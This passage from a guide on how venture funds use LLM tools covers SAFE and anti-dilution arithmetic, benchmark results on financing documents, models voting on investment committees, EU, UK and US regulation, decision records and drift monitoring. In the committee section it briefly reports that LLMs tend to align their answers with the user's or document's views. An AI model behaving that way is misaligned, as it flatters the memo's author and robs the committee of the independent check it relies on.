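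Similar traps occur in clauses that matter before any sale of the company. Anti-dilution protection compensates an investor if the company later sells shares at a lower price, by letting each preferred share convert into more than one common share. The amount of compensation depends on the formula, so an answer that mentions only "anti-dilution protection" is incomplete. Say the investor bought 2 million of the company's 10 million shares at $2.50 each, and the company then sells 2 million new shares to somebody else at $1.25. NVCA's "typical" weighted-average formula multiplies the old conversion price by (A + B) / (A + C), where A is the 10 million existing shares, B is the 1 million shares that the same money would have bought at the old price, and C is the 2 million shares actually sold. The investor's conversion price falls from $2.50 to $2.29, and their stake falls from 20% to 17.9%.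 Under a full ratchet, the conversion price falls to $1.25 and the investor's stake rises to 28.6%, even though somebody else bought all the new shares.

### How LLMs do on financing documents

There is little direct evidence on how good LLMs are at advising on startup financing. The closest test is in *What the Window Does Not Contain* (Alam, 2026). Alam knows of no other benchmark on venture-financing documents. This one has 470 questions about real US filings, including term sheets, company charters and convertible instruments. Twelve set-ups, two of them versions of the same very small model, answered every question 20 times from an extract of the document.

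Alam removed 43 defective or ambiguous questions. On the rest, the most frequent answer from each of the ten larger models was right 94% to 97% of the time. Over 20 runs, each of these models changed its answer at least once on between 6 and 29 of the roughly 427 questions. The two small versions were right less than 67% of the time and changed their answers on about a third of the questions.

However, the high scores mostly measure reading, because the clean-up removed most of the arithmetic. Alam's checks flagged 25 of the 33 questions on ownership tables and 6 of the 8 on who gets paid what in a sale. Many of the flagged extracts lacked the evidence needed to answer the question, but 17 of the flagged questions asked for an ownership percentage that a model could calculate from numbers in the extract. Across all twelve set-ups, 18.6% of the answers to these questions were unstable, meaning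 that at least one run differed from the others, compared with 8.7% for the questions that Alam kept. The two examples above involve the kind of calculation on which the models were less consistent.

Giving a model the right clause may not be enough to make its answers stable either. For ten questions whose extracts lacked the evidence, Alam replaced each extract with one of the same length that contained it. The share of unstable answers fell from 26.7% to 20.8%, but with so few questions the drop could be due to chance.

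Asking the same question several times catches some errors, because if two answers differ, at least one is wrong. But in 6.3% of the combinations of model and question, the model never gave the correct answer in 20 attempts. Asking several models also has limits. On seven of the questions Alam removed, all or nearly all of the set-ups agreed on an answer that contradicted the answer key. Alam reread the documents and found that each question allowed both readings. In three, the clause contained a limit on participation, but the extract didn't settle whether the limit applied. One person wrote the whole answer key, and the test didn't include the strongest models of 2026.

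LLMs do much worse when the answer is spread over hundreds of documents. *Does It Tie Out?* compared the shareholder records of four startups with the contracts behind them. It scored each system by F1, which weights precision and recall equally. An agent built on GPT-5.1 got 29%. It was reasonably good at catching numbers in the records that contradicted a contract, but poor at catching missing documents and shares that a contract promised but the records left out. Its score also fell from 55% to 28% as the companies got larger. The researchers' own system, which first builds a timeline of every share issue and transfer and then calculates ownership with ordinary code, got 85%. They sell that system. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. Still, an LLM that gives financing advice usually assumes the ownership table is correct, and a mistake there makes every percentage calculated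 from it wrong.

These tests cover facts. The closest study of recommendations, *How large language models incorporate venture capital into investor portfolios* (2026), is about portfolios rather than deals. Lars Hornuf and three colleagues wrote 48 profiles of imaginary investors and asked four LLMs to recommend a portfolio for each. The profiles differed in the investor's interest in venture capital, legal status, time horizon, risk tolerance and home country. The LLMs recommended more products that resemble venture capital, and fewer listed shares and bonds, to investors who wanted venture capital. They also recommended more of these products to accredited investors, who meet US tests such as a minimum income or wealth and may buy unlisted securities more freely.

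The recommended portfolios would have earned higher returns in the past, at higher risk. This is weak evidence of good advice, since the LLMs may have learned from their training data which products had done well. Their answers do respond to what a client says about herself, as an adviser's should, but this means that a client who leaves out a relevant fact may get different advice without noticing.

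None of these studies had an LLM choose between a SAFE and priced shares, or described the same deal once from the founder's side and once from the investor's. A fund would have to test its own tool to learn how it handles these cases.

### Asking for both sides of the same deal

The reviewer can run the test with just a few old deals. They write down the facts of each deal once, then make three versions by adding different openings. In the first, the client is the founder, with a goal such as "keep more than half of the shares after the next round". In the second, the client is the investor, with a goal such as "own at least 15% and be able to block a sale at a low price". The third doesn't mention a client. The reviewer enters each version in a new chat, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and asks the tool to give its calculations separately from its recommendation.

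The calculations should be identical in all three versions, because the number of shares a SAFE converts into doesn't depend on who is asking. If the founder's version shows her keeping 61.5% and the investor's version shows 56%, the tool has assumed a different kind of cap in each, and the contract will show which is right.

The recommendations, however, should differ wherever the two sides' interests do. If the tool recommends participating preferred shares to both sides, it is not tailoring its advice to the client. If it recommends a SAFE to both, the reviewer has to read the reasons, because a quick and cheap contract can suit everyone. The version with no client shows which side the tool's advice favors by default, which matters when a partner in a hurry doesn't say who is asking. Testing ten deals with three openings each, and running each opening five times, produces 150 answers.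 A spreadsheet can compare most of the numbers in them.

### Recomputing the numbers and changing the assumptions

For a real deal, the reviewer should recalculate the figures without copying the tool's formulas. Five are enough for the examples above:

- **SAFE holders' share, post-money cap:** money raised ÷ cap.
- **SAFE holders' share, pre-money cap:** money raised ÷ (cap + money raised).
- **Founders' share after the next round:** (1 − SAFE holders' share) × (1 − share sold in the round).
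- **Non-participating payout:** the preference, or the investor's share × sale price, whichever is larger.
- **Participating payout:** the preference + the investor's share × (sale price − preference), as long as the sale price covers the preference.

These formulas assume that all the SAFEs have the same cap, that the founders own everything else before the next round, and that the company has no debts or other preferred shares at the sale. If the SAFEs have different post-money caps, the reviewer adds up the percentages sold at each cap. In Y Combinator's example, a company raises $500,000 at a $5.5 million cap and $500,000 at an $8.3 million cap, selling about 15% in total.

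The reviewer should then change one assumption at a time, starting with the price of the next round. Y Combinator warns that SAFEs may convert into more of the company than expected if the next round's valuation is below the cap or close to it. Suppose the new investors buy their 20% at a pre-money valuation of $8 million instead of $20 million, including the SAFE shares. Both kinds of SAFE then normally convert at the new investors' lower price. The $3 million converts into 3/8 of the company, or 37.5%, before the new money, and the founders end up with 50% with either kind. A founder who had chosen the pre-money SAFE to protect her stake would therefore gain nothing from it when a low valuation made her dilution worse.

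If the $20 million round also creates a new pool of shares for future employees equal to 10% of the company, the founders keep 49% with post-money SAFEs. With pre-money SAFEs, they keep 51.5% if the contract counts the new pool when it sets the SAFE price, and 53.8% if it doesn't. Wilson Sonsini describes the typical pre-money SAFE as counting only the existing pool, while Y Combinator describes its original SAFE as counting the new one as well. A tool could therefore cite a reputable source for either pre-money figure, but which one is correct depends on the founders' own contract.

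### Comparing the advice with the signed document

The tool should quote the clause it relied on for every number that affects its recommendation, and the reviewer should find that clause in the signed version. Y Combinator says in its guide that only the signed agreement governs a deal. The reviewer should also check side letters and later amendments, since one of them may give an investor the right to buy more shares in the next round.

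The reviewer should also check which edition of a template the tool is using. NVCA's 2019 term sheet is still easy to find online, but the association updated its model documents in October 2025. According to Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates*, the share purchase agreement now has an optional clause for investors who pay in instalments. Under this clause, an investor who misses a later payment would have their preferred shares converted to common shares and lose the liquidation preference on shares already bought. An LLM that relies on the older template would likely miss this clause.

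An LLM may mislead a founder by saying that a term sheet isn't binding, because this is true of most of the terms but not all. NVCA's template binds the company to keep the terms confidential and not to shop for other investors. According to a footnote in the template, a term sheet marked as non-binding may still oblige both sides to negotiate in good faith under the law of Delaware, New York or the District of Columbia.

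### When to involve a qualified adviser

That footnote is the kind of point a lawyer should check, because a spreadsheet can show what a clause would pay, but not whether a court would enforce it or how it interacts with the company's charter. Y Combinator advises anyone using its forms to consult a lawyer licensed in the country where the company was formed.

Tax is similar, because the treatment can depend on the instrument and the date. For example, the US gives a tax break on gains from some shares in small companies, and WilmerHale's *2026 Venture Capital Report* (2026) discusses how a recent law affects it. The reviewer would need to ask a tax adviser whether the required holding period starts when an investor signs a SAFE or only when it converts. The reviewer can save money by sending the adviser the clause, the recalculated figures and a specific question instead of the LLM's whole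 answer.

Some financing advice is also regulated. In the US, a business paid to advise others on buying or selling securities generally has to register as an investment adviser unless it is exempt, and SAFEs and convertible notes are normally securities. Firms that advise only venture capital funds are exempt, which is one reason Hellmann and colleagues consider them relatively free to adopt AI tools. Someone who takes a commission on the money a startup raises may need to register as a broker. In the UK, a business that recommends particular shares to investors generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority.

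Unlike a fund that asks an LLM about its own deal, an angel network that charges its members and sends them an LLM's recommendations might be selling advice, even if a disclaimer calls the recommendations general information. The network should get legal advice before it starts, and agree with the vendor on who is liable if a recommendation is wrong.

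## Making the decision and answering for it

By the time a startup reaches the investment committee, the partners may have a ranking score, a checked report and recalculated deal terms. They still have to decide whether to invest, and someone must be able to explain the decision afterwards to the fund's investors, a regulator or the founder.

### What committees use AI for

Most of the firms that Hellmann and colleagues interviewed use AI to prepare for the committee meeting and leave the decision to people. Several interviewees treat an AI draft of the investment memo, the document that argues for a deal, only as a starting point. Junior investors learn by writing memos, and whoever presents a memo has to defend it. If software writes the whole memo, the fund may save a few hours, but the presenter may be unable to answer questions about it.

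Some firms have an AI critic flag weak arguments and missing evidence in the memo before the committee meets. Others use lists of warning signs to make a partner explain why she still backs a founder. These uses carry little risk, since partners lose only the time it takes to dismiss a bad objection. But a model that criticises its own memo may overlook the same problems it missed when writing it, so a different model or a colleague is probably a better critic. The interviews don't measure whether critics improved any decisions.

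Several firms had explored having a model cast an indicative vote, which the committee sees but doesn't count. They found the votes hard to interpret and worried that the models were too agreeable or too fragile to give an independent opinion.

Two firms went further. One defines its committee as two general partners plus a model, but the model has more power than an ordinary third member because the partners discuss a deal only if the model's signal is positive. The other firm has no committee and invests when the signals from several models agree. It never leads a funding round and joins only on terms fixed in advance, so another investor negotiates the price. This is the fund that replaced founder data with the track record of earlier investors, so its algorithm still relies heavily on other people's judgment. Hellmann and colleagues call both firms clear outliers and don't report their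 returns.

### Whether a model should vote

A model can apply the same written criteria to every deal, and it has no job at stake, whereas a junior analyst may hesitate to contradict the senior partner who decides on her promotion. Asking the model for a vote also gives the fund a clear answer to compare later with what happened to the company.

An extra vote improves a committee only if it adds an independent judgment. Suppose three partners are each right about 60% of deals and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote will be right about 65% of the time. Replacing one partner with a model that is also right 60% of the time doesn't change this, as long as the model's mistakes are independent too. But if the model always agrees with the partner who wrote the memo, that partner controls two of the three votes, and the committee is right only 60% of the time.

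This worry is realistic because *DealsFlow* cites several studies in which LLMs aligned their answers with the user's views or the views expressed in the document. Giving the model the evidence without the memo should help, although the pitch deck is also written to persuade.

If two partners and a model each have one vote and the majority decides, the model determines the outcome only when the partners disagree. Those are the hardest deals, and if the model votes yes in three runs out of five, the result is close to a coin toss. A software update can also change how the model votes without the partners knowing.

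Agreement may not be the right goal in venture capital. Hellmann and colleagues cite research on "championing" rules, which let one partner make an early-stage investment without majority support, and a study of MIT venture competitions in which startups that divided opinion did better. A fund persuaded by this research could let a positive signal from the model bring a deal up for discussion but not let a negative signal rule one out, which is the opposite of what the firm with a model on its committee does.

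The other objection is that somebody else has to answer for a model's vote. A partner who keeps voting for bad deals can lose her reputation and her share of the profits, but a model loses nothing. Hellmann and colleagues go further and argue that AI cannot form true conviction. Even if they are right, that wouldn't show that a model votes less accurately than a partner.

A fund can get most of the benefits of an AI vote by recording the model's recommendation before the meeting without counting it as a vote. Some of the interviewed firms already compare models' recommendations with past committee decisions. *DealsFlow* describes a related feature that alerts the committee when the model recommends approval but similar past investments mostly failed. The developers haven't evaluated this feature.

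### Who answers to whom

General partners answer to limited partners under the fund's partnership agreement. The agreement typically protects general partners from claims over honest mistakes, but not over fraud or gross negligence, so limited partners usually can't sue just because an investment failed. They have a stronger complaint if the fund broke a promise, for instance if it told them that a partner reads every application but let software reject nine in ten before a partner saw them.

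Hellmann's interviewees said that limited partners increasingly ask how a fund uses AI, and that some of them require a person to sign off on investments. A signature may reassure them without improving the decision. Similarly, in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a banker's involvement made AI advice more persuasive.

Advisers answer to their clients, even if software wrote the advice. Regulated fund managers also answer to a regulator. Vendors answer to the fund under their contract, which may protect the fund less than it expects. Software contracts often exclude any promise that the output is accurate and cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If a fund pays £30,000 a year and loses £2 million because the tool misread a company's revenue, it could recover at most £30,000 under such a contract.

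After a loss like that, the partner can point to the report, the analyst to the committee that approved the deal, and the committee to the tool. The vendor can point to a clause that tells customers to check the output. All of them may be describing their own part accurately, and still nobody accepts responsibility for the mistake. To prevent this, the fund can decide in advance who answers for each step:

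| Step | Who answers for it | What they should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting or updating the tool | A named partner | Test results and known weaknesses |
| Setting the cut-off | A named partner | Expected missed successes and samples of rejections |
| Accepting a report | The reviewer | Claims checked and errors corrected |
| Investing or declining | The members who voted | Reasons, dissent and conflicts of interest |
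| Supplying the tool as agreed | The vendor | Versions, logs and notices of changes |

A small fund will rarely persuade a vendor to accept more liability. It has a better chance of getting advance notice of model changes, copies of the logs and extracted text, and help answering questions from a regulator or founder.

### Whether ranking startups is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III is a closed list of uses that can make a stand-alone system high-risk. The entry closest to startup investing covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies). According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this entry doesn't cover systems intended only to assess the credit of companies. It also doesn't cover checks on an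 owner who backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.

A tool that ranks startups for equity investment fits the entry even less, because a fund that buys shares isn't assessing whether anyone will repay a loan. So the tool is probably not high-risk under that entry, even if it scores the founders' careers. But this hasn't been settled. The Commission's page on the guidelines shows them as a draft open for comment until 23 July 2026, and no final version appears to have been published. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, although national regulators are expected to follow the guidelines.

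Other tools at the same fund may well be high-risk:

- **Hiring.** Annex III covers recruitment and selection. Hellmann's interviewees described AI tools that produce ranked shortlists of candidates for jobs at portfolio companies.
- **Reading emotions.** Annex III also lists emotion recognition, which could cover software that judges founders by their faces or voices. Several interviewees had already rejected such tools, partly because they may penalise founders who show little expression.
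- **Personal loans.** A lender that scores a founder for a loan in her own name is evaluating a person's credit.

An accelerator that admits people before they have a company should ask a lawyer whether it is recruiting them.

A fund can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer. The Commission's draft bases the classification on what the system is intended to do, and human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't help either, because the Commission treats them as one system if their combined output materially influences the decision.

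The high-risk duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports the change, which took effect on 27 July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

From then on, *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, will require the supplier of a high-risk system to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Under *Article 26*, from the same Commission service, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with enough competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs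 for at least six months, and tell the people affected by its decisions that the system is in use.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this division of duties is lopsided because focusing on suppliers doesn't adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, for example, but can't stop a fund from giving one reviewer 80 files a day. A fund with no high-risk tools can still use the two articles as a checklist, as long as it also controls reviewers' workload.

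Two parts of the 2026 regulation already matter to ordinary funds. Organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas previously they had to ensure it. The regulation also extends the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. That basis now covers users of AI systems that aren't high-risk, but only in exceptional cases where using the data is strictly necessary. This could help a fund check whether its tool lets founders from some ethnic groups through less often.

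### Automatic rejection and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, applies whether or not a tool is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right might protect a startup's founders, but it doesn't protect the company itself.

It is difficult to judge whether rejecting a startup affects its founder significantly enough to meet the legal threshold. No court appears to have ruled on this for equity investment. A founder rejected by one fund can apply to others, which suggests that the effect is small, but it would be much larger if most funds in her field relied on the same score.

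The closest ruling is about lending. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise be left unprotected, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

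By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores individual founders and sells those scores to funds might be making automated decisions if the funds turn down nearly everyone with a low score. A fund also can't turn automated rejections into human decisions by having an employee click "reject" on 900 applications without opening them. Under guidance from European data-protection regulators, the human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority to change the decision.

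If Article 22 applies, a fund can use an automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the fund relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for human review, give their view and contest the result.

*DealsFlow* can automatically reject an application below a set score, but approving an investment requires a person to act at a final committee stage, which the fund cannot remove. This rule protects the investors' money, since the fund can spend it only after an approval, but it doesn't protect a founder whose application the software rejects before anyone reads it.

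A cautious fund could invite any rejected founder to request a human review. If 45 of 900 did, and each review took ten minutes, this would add seven and a half hours of work. But offering review afterwards would not by itself make an automated decision lawful under Article 22. A fund that believes the article applies should have a person consider each application before rejecting it, or get legal advice on one of the exceptions.

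The UK loosened its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation informs the person, lets them respond and provides human review on request. Decisions based on sensitive data face tighter limits. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

### Rules for fund managers in the UK and US

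*DealsFlow* describes the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, as technology-agnostic, meaning that it applies its existing rules to AI instead of writing special ones. The most important existing rules here are those of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which require a firm to set out what each senior manager is responsible for. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can take action against a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

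If a fund's tool gives investors false figures for months, the senior manager is better off with a dated file that shows who tested the tool, what they found and what she did about it. The vendor's good reputation is not a sufficient answer on its own. The FCA's record-keeping rules (SYSC 9) also require orderly records that let the regulator check whether the firm has complied. *DealsFlow* stores much of this information, but its developers stress that software alone cannot make a firm compliant.

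In the US, investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must act in the client's best interest. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation of the Investment Advisers Act, they must investigate an investment well enough that they don't base their advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. An adviser who forwards an unchecked AI report would find it hard to show that she had done this. The SEC proposed rules in 2023 on conflicts of interest in advisers' use of predictive technology, but withdrew them in 2025.

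The SEC has also punished false claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made such claims, without admitting or denying them. According to the SEC, Delphia claimed to use its clients' data in AI that helped choose investments, although it had no such capability, and Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Neither case involved a venture fund, but a fund that tells limited partners its AI has "read every startup in Europe" takes a similar risk.

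Venture funds get some relief from these rules, but less than they may think:

| | What venture investors may avoid | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| **US** | SEC registration, if the adviser manages only venture funds, and the detailed record-keeping rules that come with it | Fiduciary duty, short public filings, and the ban on misleading fund investors |
| **EU** | Full authorisation as a fund manager, normally if the manager has no more than €500 million in unleveraged funds that investors can't leave for five years | Registration, and the GDPR |
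| **UK** | FCA authorisation, for some small managers that only have to register, and with it the senior managers regime | Data-protection law |

In the US, an adviser's client is normally the fund, not each limited partner, but a separate SEC rule prohibits false or misleading statements to the fund's investors. Angels who invest only their own money generally have no clients, and most of these rules on managers don't apply to them. Data-protection law can still apply if they screen founders as a business activity.

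Discrimination law limits the use of separate cut-offs for each ethnic group, one possible remedy for a biased tool. In June 2024, a US appeals court blocked the venture firm Fearless Fund from running a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women, finding that it probably broke a law against racial discrimination in contracts. That case concerned grants, but a fund should get legal advice before using ethnicity or gender in its cut-offs.

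### What to record

Whichever rules apply, the fund needs a record of the evidence, scores, model version, human judgments and reasons behind each decision. *DealsFlow* is a good starting point. At the triage stage, it stores a profile of the company, the scores before and after each safeguard, the model's name, and the title and web address of each source. Later stages also store the full prompt and the model's response. A reviewer can therefore look up an old result without running the model again, which might produce a different answer.

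The triage record doesn't include the text of the web pages, however. If a page changes, a reviewer can see that the tool cited it but not what it contained at the time. A fund can fix this by saving the most important pages. The software is designed to let users add to a record but not edit it. However, it has no cryptographic check to reveal tampering. A fund can reduce this risk by storing a dated copy of each record with an outside administrator.

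The example below is invented. It uses *DealsFlow*'s weights and adds several fields for human judgment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company and request | Tidewell, which makes sensors that find leaks in water pipes, wants £600,000 |
| Material received | Pitch deck from 1 September and contracts from 8 September, saved unchanged |
| Tool | Version 3.2, with the exact LLM version, prompt and settings attached |
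| Rule in force | Recommend declining below 70 points; Priya Nair set this cut-off on 5 January |
| Sources | Eleven, with saved copies of the four that matter most |
| Total score | 73.2 at first, 72.6 after the cap, 69.2 after the second pass |
| Tool's recommendation | Decline; traction fell from 82 to 58 because no outside source supported "four paying utilities" |
| Reviewer's first view | Helen Marsh gave 76 at 10:05 and saw the tool's score at 10:12 |
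| Checks | Marsh read the contracts and called all four utilities; three pay and one is on a free trial |
| Response to the tool | Override |
| Reason | "The tool didn't have the contracts. Three utilities pay a total of £84,000 a year." |
| Kind of reason | New fact (the other options are tool error and instinct) |
| Best argument against | Two of the three contracts end in March |
| Conflicts of interest | None declared |
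| Votes | Marsh and Nair for; Daniel Okafor against, because of the renewals |
| Decision | Invest £300,000 now and £300,000 if both contracts renew; all three signed on 16 September |
| Forecast and next check | 70% chance that both renew; Okafor checks on 1 April |

This record lets another partner test Marsh's reasoning. The total was 0.8 points below the cut-off, and a traction score of 63 instead of 58 would have been enough to pass. Three paying utilities could easily justify those five points, even though the fourth was on a free trial. If Marsh had written only "strong team, good market", the partner couldn't tell whether she had found an error or just liked the founders.

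The record also shows that Marsh scored the company before she saw the tool's result. Okafor's dissent has its own entry, so later readers can see that the vote was two to one. If Tidewell fails because a competitor copies its sensor, the record will show that Marsh correctly identified the paying customers and that nobody listed competition as the main risk.

Funds must decide how long to keep these records. The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk logs is far too short for learning from investments whose results take eight years to emerge. But the GDPR doesn't let organisations keep personal data for longer than they need it. A fund could keep full records of its investments and, after a fixed period, remove founders' names and other identifying details from the records of startups it rejected. Founders may also have a right to see what the fund stores about them, including opinions,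 so reviewers should write reasons they would be willing to defend to the founder.

### Reasons for agreeing with the tool

*DealsFlow* requires a written justification for every override, and stores it with the user's identity and the time. This discourages careless overrides and gives the fund a record to learn from. But if only overrides need reasons, agreeing with the tool is easier. Suppose a partner reviews 60 startups and doubts the tool's answer on ten of them. If justifying an override takes five minutes and agreeing takes one click, acting on all her doubts would take 50 minutes. Late in the day, she may accept some of the answers she doubts to save time.

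Overriding the tool is also riskier for her career. If the company fails, the file contains a signed paragraph explaining her mistake if she overrode the tool, but only a tick if she agreed with it. Many reviewers already defer to a tool's recommendation, and this rule gives them two more reasons to do so.

The fund can require reasons for both choices. "I agree with the analysis" shouldn't count, because a reviewer can write that without reading it. She should name the most important fact she checked herself and the best argument against her decision. This takes little time at the committee stage. Funds in the survey by Gompers and colleagues averaged ten partner reviews per closed deal. At that rate, a fund that closes five deals a year makes about 50 such decisions, and writing the reasons at three minutes each takes two and a half hours a year.

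Early screening involves too many startups for this, but the software can prompt the reviewer for reasons whenever she overrides it and in a random tenth of the cases where she agrees, chosen only after she submits her decision. Overriding will still take more effort on average, but she can no longer be sure that agreeing will let her avoid giving reasons.

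## Monitoring the tool after adoption

The fund's decision records will eventually show whether the tool led to better investments, but that takes too long to serve as a warning. The fund also needs measures that change within weeks.

### Why returns come too late

A fund that makes ten investments a year will have made 50 after five years, but only the 20 from the first two years will be at least three years old. The fund can learn little from the younger ones. In the *DealsFlow* data, Sapphire had written off none of its investments from the last two years, 14% of those between two and three years old, and about 30% of the older ones. Large gains take even longer. Only 8% of the investments three to five years old had reached more than twice their cost, compared with 31% of those older than five.

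At those rates, about six of the 20 older companies would be write-offs. The developers calculated that even with 142 mature investments, the margin of error on an AUC is about 0.10 either way. The same formula gives about 0.26 for 20 investments, so a tool with a true AUC of 0.65 could measure anywhere from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.91. The fund would need about 17 years to collect 142 investments that are at least three years old. By then, the vendor will probably have replaced the model many times, so the result would not describe the current one.

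### Measures that change sooner

Five measures respond faster, but each has more than one explanation:

| Measure | Possible warning | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections per report | A rise, if reports contain more errors | Reviewers check more carefully; a fall may mean they have stopped checking |
| Overrides, counted separately for "invest" and "decline" | A rise, if the tool has got worse | Applicants have changed; a fall may mean less attentive reviewers |
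| Agreement between the tool and scores that reviewers entered first | A fall, if the tool has changed | A new reviewer has different standards |
| Minutes per review | A sharp fall, if reviewers skip checks | Practice or clearer reports |
| Make-up of the shortlist | Fewer startups from one group | Fewer startups from that group applied |

The *DealsFlow* study offers a rough baseline of 29 corrections in 20 reports. A fund with the same underlying error rate would see about 19 to 40 corrections in 20 reports by chance, so a rise from 29 to 35 is little evidence that the tool has become less accurate.

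Changes in the two kinds of override can cancel out in the total. If overrides of "decline" fall from 10 to 3 while overrides of "invest" rise from 10 to 17, the total stays at 20, but the fund turns away 14 more startups.

A falling override rate is hard to interpret without the scores that reviewers entered before seeing the tool's scores. Suppose reviewers initially disagree with the tool on 25 of 100 startups in spring and override it on 20. In autumn, they again disagree on 25 of 100 but override it on only 8. They disagree just as often as before, so they must be deferring to the tool more. That may be sensible if the tool has proved accurate, but the fund should use planted errors to check. If initial disagreements had also fallen, to 10, the tool might have improved, or the reviewers might have learned to score like it.

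When a model's output repeatedly differs from the partners' past decisions, some of the firms that Hellmann and colleagues interviewed either refine the model or conclude that the partners know something the model can't capture. If a fund retrains its tool after every such difference, the tool will end up reproducing the partners' decisions, and agreement will rise even if the fund isn't choosing better companies.

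Review times are the weakest of the five measures, since the MIT Solve screeners who deferred to GPT-4 were not noticeably faster. The fund should again compare pass rates for the shortlist, because the mix of applicants changes from month to month.

### Changes that nobody at the fund chose

A vendor can replace the LLM inside a tool overnight. Some of the best measurements of how this affects scores come from essay grading. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLMs grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The LLMs included five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same company, and the average score shifted in all five pairs, by −133, −71, −19, +45 and +125 points. The largest shift is equivalent to about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

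Suppose a new version of a tool scores every startup 13 points lower while the cut-off stays at 70. A startup that would have scored 80 now gets 67, and nobody reads its deck. The AUC doesn't change, because the startups are still in the same order. The vendor could truthfully report that the new version ranks as well as the old one, even though fewer startups now reach a human. In hiring, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that the same score means different things from different LLMs, and it recommends small pilot studies to calibrate them for each job.

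The fund may not be able to go back to the old version of the tool. During Sunkavalli's study, one provider withdrew access to an older model, which then refused all 12 essays he used to check for changes.

Data can change too. If a vendor loses its source of employee numbers, a growing company may appear to have no staff. *DealsFlow* rotates between search engines and stores results for only 24 hours, so it can score the same deck on different evidence a day later. The fund's own staff can also change the tool's output by rewording a prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports that small choices of wording or model changed the results of labelling business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points.

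### When the same deck gets two scores

Even if nothing changes, an LLM may score the same deck differently on a second run. Developers often try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) did both and had four LLMs compare the same pairs of answers ten times. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Where the main model's verdicts varied, the flip rate was about 40%.

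Lau (2026) found something similar for numerical scores in *Same Input, Different Scores*. At zero temperature, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores were almost constant over ten runs, but the other four models' scores varied. Their scores for an answer's completeness varied more than their scores for its relevance or accuracy. Criteria such as founder quality are vaguer than completeness, so scores for them may vary even more.

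Averages can hide this variation. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an unchanged rerun moved the overall result by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. That matters to a founder, who gets only one outcome. But the changes may be concentrated near the cut-off. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), about 3% of one model's verdicts on a set of chemistry answers changed over five passes, and all the verdicts that changed were close to the pass/fail line.

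Agents may vary more because they take more steps. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents analyse identical financial data repeatedly. For three of the models, two runs with the same model reached different conclusions 12% to 20% of the time, and for a fourth they differed more often.

Other studies found more consistent scores. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), an LLM inferred people's ratings of an experience from their written comments. It gave the same rating in all three runs for 80.9% of 11,020 cases, and nearly all the others differed by only one point. Liu and colleagues scored 20 startups 20 times with their own system and saw very few differences. Because results vary so much between studies, a fund has to measure how consistent its own tool is.

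Averaging several runs makes scores steadier but can't remove mistakes the model makes every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated that ten ratings from one model were worth only one to two independent ratings. Sunkavalli also found that repeated grading made scores more consistent but not more accurate.

### Rescoring 100 fixed decks

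A fund can detect most of these changes by keeping 100 old decks and rescoring them after every change. About half should be decks that scored within a few points of the cut-off, and the rest should be chosen at random. The fund should save the evidence the tool used for each deck and not tell the vendor which decks are in the set.

The fund first scores the same set of decks several times with nothing changed, to see how many cross the cut-off by chance. Suppose about 6 cross between runs, 3 in each direction, but after an update 19 cross, 17 of them from pass to fail. Chance alone would almost never produce such a lopsided result, so the new version is probably stricter.

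If the average score has fallen by four points, the fund can lower the cut-off by four and count again how many decks have changed sides since the update. If only about 6 have, the new version was mostly just stricter. If 15 have, with similar numbers in each direction, the two versions disagree about which startups are good, and changing the cut-off won't fix that. The fund then effectively has a new tool and should repeat its backtest.

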